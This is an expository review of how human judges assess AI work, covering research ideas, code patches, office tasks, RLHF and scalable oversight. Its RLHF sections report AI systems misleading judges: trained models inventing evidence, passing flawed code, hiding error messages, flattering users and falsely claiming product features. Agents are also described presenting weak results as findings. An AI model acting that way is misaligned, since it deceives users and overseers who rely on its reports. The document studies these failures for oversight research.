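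Some of what experts dislike may be noticeable only across many texts. A phrase that seems fresh in one story is tiresome in the fiftieth, just as the name Emily was no clue to someone reading a single article. An editor who reads hundreds of submissions and a customer who reads one book could therefore judge the same page differently, and both could be right about its value to them. To measure this, researchers would have to give general readers many stories by the same model and see whether their ratings fell as they read more.

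## Code, research and office work judged before and after use

A poem only has to be read, but a research idea also has to hold up in an experiment, and code has to work inside a program that other people maintain. Judging only the proposal or the code is much like judging a translation one sentence at a time. Translators who did that leaned towards the machine, but they leaned towards the human when they judged whole articles.

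### Research ideas before and after the experiment

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), from a team at Stanford University, compared research ideas from an AI system with ideas from 49 experts in natural language processing, the field that builds language models. Another group of 79 researchers reviewed all the ideas without knowing which came from a person, and rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel and slightly less feasible.

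Many of these ratings were predictions. One reviewer wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that it might just as easily not work at all. The Stanford team therefore had other researchers carry out the ideas, as Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) describe in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*.

Each of 43 researchers chose some topics and received a random idea on one of them. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the data set but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who again didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews.

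| Average score, 1–10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. On effectiveness, they went from 1.17 points ahead to 0.66 points behind. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

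The study is good evidence that the AI's lead disappeared and weaker evidence that the human ideas ended up better. The human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty when every review is counted separately. But reviews of the same paper are not independent, and when each idea's reviews are averaged into one score, none of the final differences is significant.

Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers found the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas) and gave the code for both the same average score. The people working on human ideas spent more hours on them (113 versus 94) but knew their topics slightly less well. The researchers also didn't pick ideas for their high scores. Doing so would have made some decline likely by chance alone.

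Part of the explanation is that the AI system proposed work that few people would do. Six of its ideas called for human evaluation. One called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which excited the idea's first reviewers. The researcher who carried it out used an automatic judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for this. But leaving out all six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

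With results to examine, the reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely beat a simple prompt. First impressions were a poor guide to which ideas would work, whether the ideas came from people or AI. Scores before and after execution correlated only weakly, and for the AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative.

All the ideas were about ways to prompt language models, and the AI ones came from a 2024 model, so the result may not apply to other research or newer systems. Some AI ideas did well. One, on trimming irrelevant context from long answers, scored 5.0 overall after execution, a point above the human average.

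### Whole papers graded by people who know the question

By 2026, agents could run the experiments as well. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

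They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed directions close to the authors' own. But they abandoned those directions after testing them on small, hand-picked or made-up data sets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent.

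More criticism didn't help much. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The experiment also had no human control, since the original authors had worked for months and nobody else tried to answer the same questions in six days. It therefore shows that the agents fell well short of a top conference's standard, but not that they did worse than people would have in the same time.

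AI-written papers have fared better with blind reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues list one system that had three manuscripts reviewed for a 2025 workshop, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold. Another system's paper got into the main programme of a leading conference on language technology, although people had helped prepare it.

They give these successes little weight, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. Reviewing is also erratic. NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But human papers go through the same process, so an acceptance is some evidence that an AI paper looks as good as many human ones. It is poor evidence that the findings are correct, since reviewers have a few hours and aren't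 expected to check every line.

### Code that passes the tests

Programmers can quickly check whether code works by running it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects and uses automatic tests to check whether an AI system's patch, or change to the code, fixes each one. In practice, a project's maintainers also read a patch before merging it into the main code, and they may reject one that works.

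METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by five AI models and 47 patches by people that the projects had merged. Nearly all of the AI patches had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these human patches. METR took that as the best result anyone could expect and adjusted the AI figures to match:

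adjusted rate = share of AI patches accepted / 0.68.

A model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would therefore get an adjusted rate of 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 points below their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

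METR's margin of error understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap, because it is calculated as if the 68 percent acceptance rate for human patches were exact. That rate is based on only 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent. Across that range, the model with 34 percent accepted would have an adjusted rate of between 42 and 62 percent.

The conditions also differed for humans and AI. The human patches had gone through rounds of comments before the projects merged them, while the models had one attempt. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which spared the AI patches one common complaint. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce mergeable work, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the faults. The newest model it tested dates from 2025.

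An earlier METR comparison covered 18 harder tasks and one model, and its reviewers were METR staff who knew the code came from an AI. The 2026 study is much better evidence because its reviewers were real maintainers who were not told where the code came from.

Tests can also underrate AI output. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that takes a different approach. METR checked for this by having maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 problems, and they found a wrongly rejected fix for only one problem. On this benchmark, then, the tests' errors mostly made AI output look better than it was.

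### Grading by what a maintainer would merge

The software company Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. For each task in FrontierCode, a maintainer wrote down what a patch must do before it could enter the project. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how the scoring works. Some criteria are blockers, which would stop a merge, and others, such as readability, only affect the score:

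score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker; otherwise, the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

One task asks for a new function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The program prints the same text either way, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. A maintainer would object to the code now, even though it would pass a test of the program's output.

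Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, introduced larger tasks from more projects, with 43 percent more blockers. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
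| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at the release. The five models in the table were within 11 points of each other on the older version and are now 28 points apart. Harder texts also widen the gaps between translation systems. Cognition changed both the tasks and the criteria, so it is unclear from the scores which change widened the gap between the models.

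A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so a score of 45.5 percent means that at least 45.5 percent of the patches were good enough to merge, and probably more. Tests and a language model apply the maintainers' criteria without a maintainer looking at each patch, so the result is only a prediction of what a maintainer would decide. Such predictions can't be perfect, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

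More importantly, FrontierCode has no human score. In 80 percent of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because Cognition's checks found subtle problems in the original. In one case, an AI agent found a security flaw in the human code. Some of the merged human patches would presumably fail the benchmark too. A score below 50 percent therefore shows that AI agents often miss a demanding standard, but not that they miss it more often than human programmers do. Having other experienced contributors attempt the same tasks would settle that.

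### When running the code favours the machine

AI agents do best against people when the goal is a number that a computer can measure. FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, takes 48 published computer science papers with their code and deletes the part that implements each paper's main contribution. An agent then has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that outperforms the original. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks, two Gemini models on 26 each, and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

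Nobody's taste affects this result, because both versions run on the same workloads. Kirgis and colleagues list similar cases, including agents that beat the best human result at speeding up the training of a small language model. In these cases the fuller check makes AI work look better, as it also does in mathematics when a computer verifies a proof.

But before the agent started, the researchers had already chosen a problem worth solving, built the surrounding code and decided what to measure. They may also not have made their own code as fast as they could, since a paper needs only to show that its idea works. The benchmark is consistent with the two rejected papers, in which agents handled the engineering but misjudged which experiments would answer the question.

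### Office work and the GDPval comparison

Most professional work has neither automatic tests nor maintainers. OpenAI built *GDPval* to compare AI with professionals on this kind of work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American gross domestic product (GDP), which gives it its name.

People in those occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote the tasks and based each one on work they had done. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or legal document. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks and used these for the main comparison. A professional needs almost seven hours on average to complete one of the 220.

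Other professionals from the same occupation then saw the request and ranked the unlabeled competing products. OpenAI collected three attempts per task from each model and had three people grade each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Two graders agreed 71 percent of the time. Graders could sometimes guess the source because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok's output occasionally included its own name.

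At the first release, in 2025, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues write that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", but that figure doesn't support the claim. They list win rates of 12.5 percent for GPT-4o, 35.2 percent for o3 and 39.0 percent for GPT-5.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that a newer model, GPT-5.2, won or tied 70.9 percent of GDPval comparisons. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest later models. The company nevertheless advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

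Appearance accounts for some of the wins. Claude Opus 4.1 came out ahead overall and did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. When OpenAI improved GPT-5's tools and told it to check its files for visual faults, the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. The new prompt raised its win rate by five percentage points. Clients do care whether a document is legible, but a wrong figure in a neat table is easier to miss than a black square, even for graders who spent almost two hours on a task.

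### What a single hand-over leaves out

A win in GDPval ends the test, whereas at work someone still has to decide whether to use the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate what this costs. Suppose a professional has the model try a task, reviews the result and does the job from scratch if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's time, R the time for the review, w the model's win rate and H the time the professional would need alone. For GPT-5 this comes to about

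4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

compared with 404 minutes without the model. GPT-5 produced its files 90 times faster than a person, but the whole job went only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-4o it would have taken longer than working alone. The estimate is somewhat hard on the models. It assumes that a professional never repairs a flawed draft, and it leaves out the time that someone would normally spend reviewing a colleague's work.

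This sum leaves out rare, expensive mistakes. OpenAI had more experts review the comparisons GPT-5 lost, and they rated about 3 percent of its losing work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If GPT-5 lost 61 percent of all comparisons, that is nearly 2 percent of its work, or about one task in 55. The average task takes $361 worth of a professional's time. By the author's calculation, a firm that used the output without review would lose everything it saved if each catastrophe cost about $20,000. The experts didn't rate the human work this way, so the human rate of such mistakes is unknown.

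The same second look also improved GPT-5's record. The new experts re-examined only its losses, and in 23 percent of the ratings they preferred its product to the one it had lost to. Most of this apparent correction is ordinary disagreement between graders. If 23 percent of the losses became wins, GPT-5 would gain 14 points, but if the same share of its wins became losses, it would lose nine.

GDPval's requests also include almost everything the model needs to know. In a separate trial, OpenAI cut the requests to 42 percent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a number in the files, and GPT-5 did worse. Real clients often leave out more, and may not know what they want until they see a draft. GDPval excludes work that depends on talking to other people or on knowledge that nobody has written down. Models also won less often on longer tasks, which usually involve more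 of both.

A fairer test would let a client send the work back several times, then count the hours spent and the errors that came to light after a few months. It isn't clear whether this would favor human professionals, who can ask what the client meant, or models, which can produce a new version in minutes. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied revised their work dozens of times without fundamentally changing their approach, so quick new versions may not be better.

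## What a preference measures when the judge knows less than the system

Judges may choose an AI's work over a professional's about half the time because the two are equally good, because the judges can't see a serious fault in the AI's work, or because they can hardly tell good work from bad. A small model of a single comparison shows what evidence would separate these explanations.

### A model of one comparison

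Suppose each piece of work has a visible quality v, which the judge can assess, and a hidden quality h, which the judge cannot. Its true quality is v + h. A client reading a market report can judge the writing and the argument, but can't tell that a figure was copied wrongly from a spreadsheet without opening the spreadsheet. A fault can also be visible to one judge and hidden from another, as when professional translators noticed omissions that researchers missed.

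Let d be the machine's visible quality minus the human's. The judge perceives this difference with a random error ε, which is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, and prefers the machine if d + ε > 0. That happens when ε > −d. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, this is as likely as ε < d, so

P(machine preferred) = P(ε < d) = Φ(d / σ).

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Φ(0) is 50 percent and Φ(1) is about 84 percent. Hidden quality doesn't appear in the formula.

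These models go back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. AI developers mostly use the closely related Bradley–Terry model, which replaces Φ with the similar logistic curve 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*). *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds the judge's guess about the unseen part to what the judge can see. The guess makes no difference if the judge expects the same hidden quality from both sides, as seems natural in a blind test.

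### Three ways to get an even split

In the table, quality is in points, and a careful judge has a σ of 20. This is realistic because the professional translators who tested side-by-side rating differed by at least 17 points on average when they scored the same translation.

| Case | Visible difference | Hidden difference | σ | Machine preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | 0 | 0 | 20 | Φ(0) = 50% |
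| Hidden defect | 0 | −20 | 20 | Φ(0) = 50% |
| Noisy judge | −5 | 0 | 100 | Φ(−0.05) ≈ 48% |

The machine is as good as the human in the first case, 20 points worse in the second and 5 points worse in the third. Collecting more judgments helps only in the third case, where about 4,900 would give a tester a good chance of detecting that the true rate is 48 percent. A tester could not detect the hidden defect in the second case with any number of judgments, because the true rate there is exactly 50 percent.

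A machine that is 20 points better in ways the judge can't see also wins 50 percent of comparisons. If it is 5 points worse in ways the judge can see as well, perhaps because its answers express doubt, it wins only Φ(−0.25) ≈ 40 percent, despite being 15 points better overall. Lang and colleagues define overestimation error as the amount by which work looks better than it is, and underestimation error as the amount by which it looks worse.

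### Telling the cases apart

A tester could repeat the comparison with more context, judges who have more expertise, or both. Suppose the added context makes every hidden quality visible and the experts have a σ of 20.

| Case | First test | Same judges, full context | Experts, full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hidden defect | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| Noisy judge | 48% | 48% | 40% |

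In practice the results are less clear-cut, because experts may have different tastes as well as being better at spotting faults, and they may miss some faults too. An even split that remains after both changes is still much better evidence of equal quality than the first result was.

Researchers can test judges directly by planting errors, as the 2018 tests did with damaged translations. If a planted fault is visible and worth 10 points, careful judges prefer the intact version Φ(0.5) ≈ 69 percent of the time and noisy judges only 54 percent. If the fault is hidden, both groups choose the intact version 50 percent of the time. The planted fault therefore has to be as subtle as the errors the judges need to catch.

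Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that crowd workers noticed irrelevant answers but missed many factual errors. When the researchers included chatbot answers written for a different question, the workers scored these lower more than 97 percent of the time. In a later round with a similar set-up, workers marked factual errors in only 4.3 percent of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3 percent of a sample they checked carefully.

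Later outcomes measure visible and hidden quality together. AI research ideas, for example, lost their lead over human ideas once researchers ran the experiments. But outcomes take time, and because luck affects them, a tester needs many of them.

### Training on what judges can see

Developers also use preferences to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

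Shapira and colleagues work out how such training changes any other trait of the outputs. If r is the reward and β the strength of the training, then for weak training the average of a trait g changes by approximately

β × Cov(g, r),

where the covariance is positive if outputs with more of the trait tended to get higher rewards before training. If judges reward only what they can see, r is the visible quality v, and the formula gives

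change in visible quality ≈ β × Var(v)

change in hidden quality ≈ β × Cov(h, v).

A variance can't be negative, so visible quality rises whenever outputs differ in it. Hidden quality can rise or fall. If visible quality has a standard deviation of 10, hidden quality has one of 20, and β is 0.05, visible quality rises by 5 points. Hidden quality rises by 6 points if its correlation with visible quality is 0.6, stays the same if the two are uncorrelated, and falls by 6 if the correlation is −0.6. In the last case the outputs become a point worse overall, yet a careful judge would prefer an average new output to an average old one about 60 percent of the time.

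Apparent and actual quality are plausibly positively correlated when the same skill produces both, since a writer who understands a subject tends to explain it clearly. The correlation is likely to be negative when concealing a fault improves the impression. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can send error messages where the user never sees them. If the user takes the absence of errors as a good sign, training rewards hiding them. The assistant may also learn to waste effort on looking good, such as by filling its log with needless detail. In their model, if training on partial observations fails to produce the best behaviour, it produces at least one of these two faults.

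Researchers can measure flattery. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing replies higher scores on average. Keeping the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement with the error more common on those questions and less common on the others. Training on preferences therefore doesn't always make a system less truthful, since the corrections scored higher on most of these questions.

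In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to advise shoppers, with a larger model standing in for the human judges. When the judge rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases fell, eventually below zero, so that buying nothing would have been better. One trained model told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two televisions had it, although neither did. When the judge saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, satisfaction and value rose together. Training used simulated judges and outcomes, but the method also led to better choices and higher satisfaction in a separate study with real people.

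### Judges who approved more wrong answers

The best-known experiment on whether such training misleads real people used small models from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people check answers from models before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage and the model's argument for its choice. In the other, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

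The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about reading passages, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. In the programming task, code earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

| Before → after training | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
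|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in the three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models got better at inventing evidence and at defending one answer consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent as long on the trained models' output as on the earlier output, or slightly longer, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

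Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute how much that paper's results show about ordinary training. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that the model being trained could not work out the answers to about 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward models were not given the passages, so the reward could depend only on how convincing an argument sounded.

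Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward, using a newer model and letting it reason before answering. They gave the full passage to both this model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose.

The human measurements stand despite the dispute, because people did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers. But correctness was almost entirely hidden from the reward model during training, so only persuasiveness could earn a reward. Once the reward model could check an answer against the passage, correctness improved. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when the reward has no connection to the truth, but not of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. Chandna and colleagues did not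 repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether people would also approve more of the wrong answers that remain after the repaired training. They also didn't rerun the programming task, where the cuts were less severe.

### Confidence, length and formatting

A judge who can't check a fact may rely on tone instead. Hosking and colleagues asked language models to answer either cautiously or with authority. They then compared the factual errors marked by crowd workers with those the researchers found.

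| Tone of the answers | Errors according to crowd workers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unchanged | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers had the order backwards, finding the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. They also got the lowest scores for overall quality. The researchers' percentages seem to rest on only 6, 12 and 14 errors in about 50 to 60 answers each, so the true differences between the tones are uncertain. It is much clearer that crowd workers missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

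Factual errors also had little effect on scores when people noticed them. In another part of the study, one group marked errors in 900 outputs and another gave each output an overall score. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

People may not realise what they are rewarding. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 chatbot answers rated by 1,396 people, who had first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and safety. Length, formatting and refusals, which the survey hadn't mentioned, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as textual measures of the qualities it had asked about. People did have some awareness of their own tastes, since those who asked for shorter answers in their comments gave length less weight.

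Style can also lead people to prefer one of two equally accurate pieces of work. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed with a human's and an AI's comments on individual sentences about equally often, but 43.9 percent preferred the AI's set of comments as a whole and 23.4 percent preferred the human's. The paper suggests that the AI's comments were better formatted and easier to follow, which may be a real advantage for a reader.

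People don't always prefer longer text. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers tended to prefer a model's stories more when its sentences were shorter than its competitor's (a correlation of −0.59 over 60 pairs). That pattern came mainly from OpenAI's models, so another difference in their writing could explain it.

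### Style corrections on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena's ranking rests on millions of quick votes, which makes it vulnerable to such effects. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran the site introduced a correction. Its ordinary ranking gives each model a strength s such that the log-odds of model A beating model B are s(A) − s(B). The correction adds terms for style:

log-odds = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

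Each z measures a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give it. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and the group then normalises the result. An answer of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts as much longer than one of 20, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens count as nearly equal.

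The weight was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for lists, headings and bold type. If the normalisation gives each z a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer would beat an equally strong one about 56 percent of the time. The correction lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

LMSYS acknowledges that a correlation doesn't show why people prefer longer answers. A longer answer may explain its reasoning and deserve to win, in which case the length correction takes away credit for substance. Although the correction can remove a taste for long answers from the ranking, it can't give a model credit for a correct fact that no voter checked.

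Leaderboards have since corrected for more features. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, introduced a control for emotional tone after newer models had become more expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. The site now called Arena reports in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) that it found two new biases in votes on comparisons made from ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat had an advantage. The site has corrected for both since May 2026. In August 2025, it did not correct its ranking of search systems for style, because style affected those votes differently.

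A developer can also tune a model specifically to win votes. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta's entry, a version of Llama 4 Maverick, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena added the public version and tightened its rules.

For AI agents, Arena now also counts what happens during the work, such as whether users download the files or have to repeat a request. These signals are closer to outcomes than votes are, but they can miss errors too. In October 2026 Arena replaced its measure of command-line mistakes, partly because the old rules missed errors hidden by the way agents combined commands.

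### When judging is easier than producing

The usual reply to these worries is that judging is often easier than producing. A diner can tell that a soup is good without being able to cook it, and anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute. People who know less than a system might therefore still be able to supervise it.

A judge who knows less than the system can assess its output most reliably when a short check covers everything that matters. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find, although a person must still confirm that it proves the right statement. Tests are a weaker check because a program can pass all of them and still fail on other inputs. In Wen and colleagues' pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark had 34 per problem.

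Comparison also makes judging easier, since the judge only has to see which of two outputs is better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested this using outputs created with a known order of quality. Annotators recovered that order better by comparing pairs than by scoring each output against a list of criteria, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.15. Comparing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7. Single comparisons were still often wrong. Combining many judgments cancels out independent mistakes but doesn't correct for a fault that every judge misses.

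Judging work is no easier than doing it when the judge has to redo it. To notice that a summary has left out an important point, a judge has to read the original. The passages in Wen and colleagues' reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, which would take a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace, but the judges had three minutes. The correct answers came from people with no time limit, so the task was well within human ability, and the judges missed errors because of the deadline.

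Judges can't detect some qualities however much time they have. A diner can't taste salmonella, and an investor can't see next year's market in a well-argued forecast. Training a system on judges' approval also makes judging harder, because it favours the mistakes they are least likely to catch. Even where judging is easier than producing, it may still be too hard for the judge. For example, checking a new jet engine design takes less skill than inventing it, but still far more than most people have.

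## Ways to judge work that the judge cannot fully check

Collecting more votes doesn't help when every voter misses the same fault. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to help people supervise systems that know more than they do, a problem known as scalable oversight. Most methods give the judge something extra, such as a conversation with the system, a list of suspected errors or an argument for the other side.

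### Non-experts between the machine and the experts

To find out whether such help works, a tester needs someone who already knows the right answers. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test, now called sandwiching, that uses a task on which an AI system is more capable than the judges but less capable than experts. The judges do the task with the system's help but without the experts' help, and the tester then compares their answers with the experts' answers. A method that works in this test might also work later on tasks where no expert can check the result.

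In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on exam-style factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Part of the gain may have come simply from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

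If a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and the model gets a share a right, that strategy gives

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × a,

assuming the model does equally well on the questions the person knows and the rest. With k at 20 percent and a at 75 percent, the team scores 80 percent and beats both members, although the person never caught the model in a mistake. The gain over the model alone is k × (1 − a), which is 5 points here but only 1 point for a model that is right 95 percent of the time. This doesn't explain why teams also did better on questions about long passages, where people and models may have had complementary skills.

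Recchia and colleagues ran a new test with questions that few participants could answer on their own. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants got four questions, each with two possible answers. They made a first guess, talked with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of the four.

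Accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent after the conversation, but the model alone scored significantly higher, at 75 percent. By the author's calculation, the participants corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers but rejected about 100 of its 576 right ones, so they would have done better by accepting every answer.

Some of the 72 corrections did involve real checking. In 40 cases, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several questions. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. Looking for contradictions won't work on a system that is consistently wrong, and Wen and colleagues' trained models had become better at defending one answer consistently.

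The participants had spent only about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up, so Recchia and colleagues designed a second study that allowed more time and online research. They paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to work through 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of research per question. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75 percent of the time. Half also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up. The list for a Lojban question included the exact meanings of two verbs, one for crying and one for screaming.

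Experts confirmed that, whenever the model's answer was wrong, at least one suggestion was likely to point a non-expert in the right direction. But participants who saw the suggestions got 73 percent right and those who didn't got 74 percent, which was not a significant difference. After up to 16 hours of research each, neither group on average beat the model's own score. Their research also made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

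A warning may not prevent this. In the fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), participants see a note under the AI's findings warning them to be careful because the information could be misleading. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and many still followed it when it was wrong.

These results are consistent with a 2024 review of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to outperform both the people and the AI when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The studies used models from 2023. Stronger models make it harder for people to do better than they would by simply accepting the model's answer.

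### Arguments for both answers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The method relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones when an equally capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

Half of the participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study read a very short debate, with one argument for each answer, before talking to the model. They ended up with 73 percent right, compared with 69 percent for those who read no arguments, but their improvement was not significantly larger.

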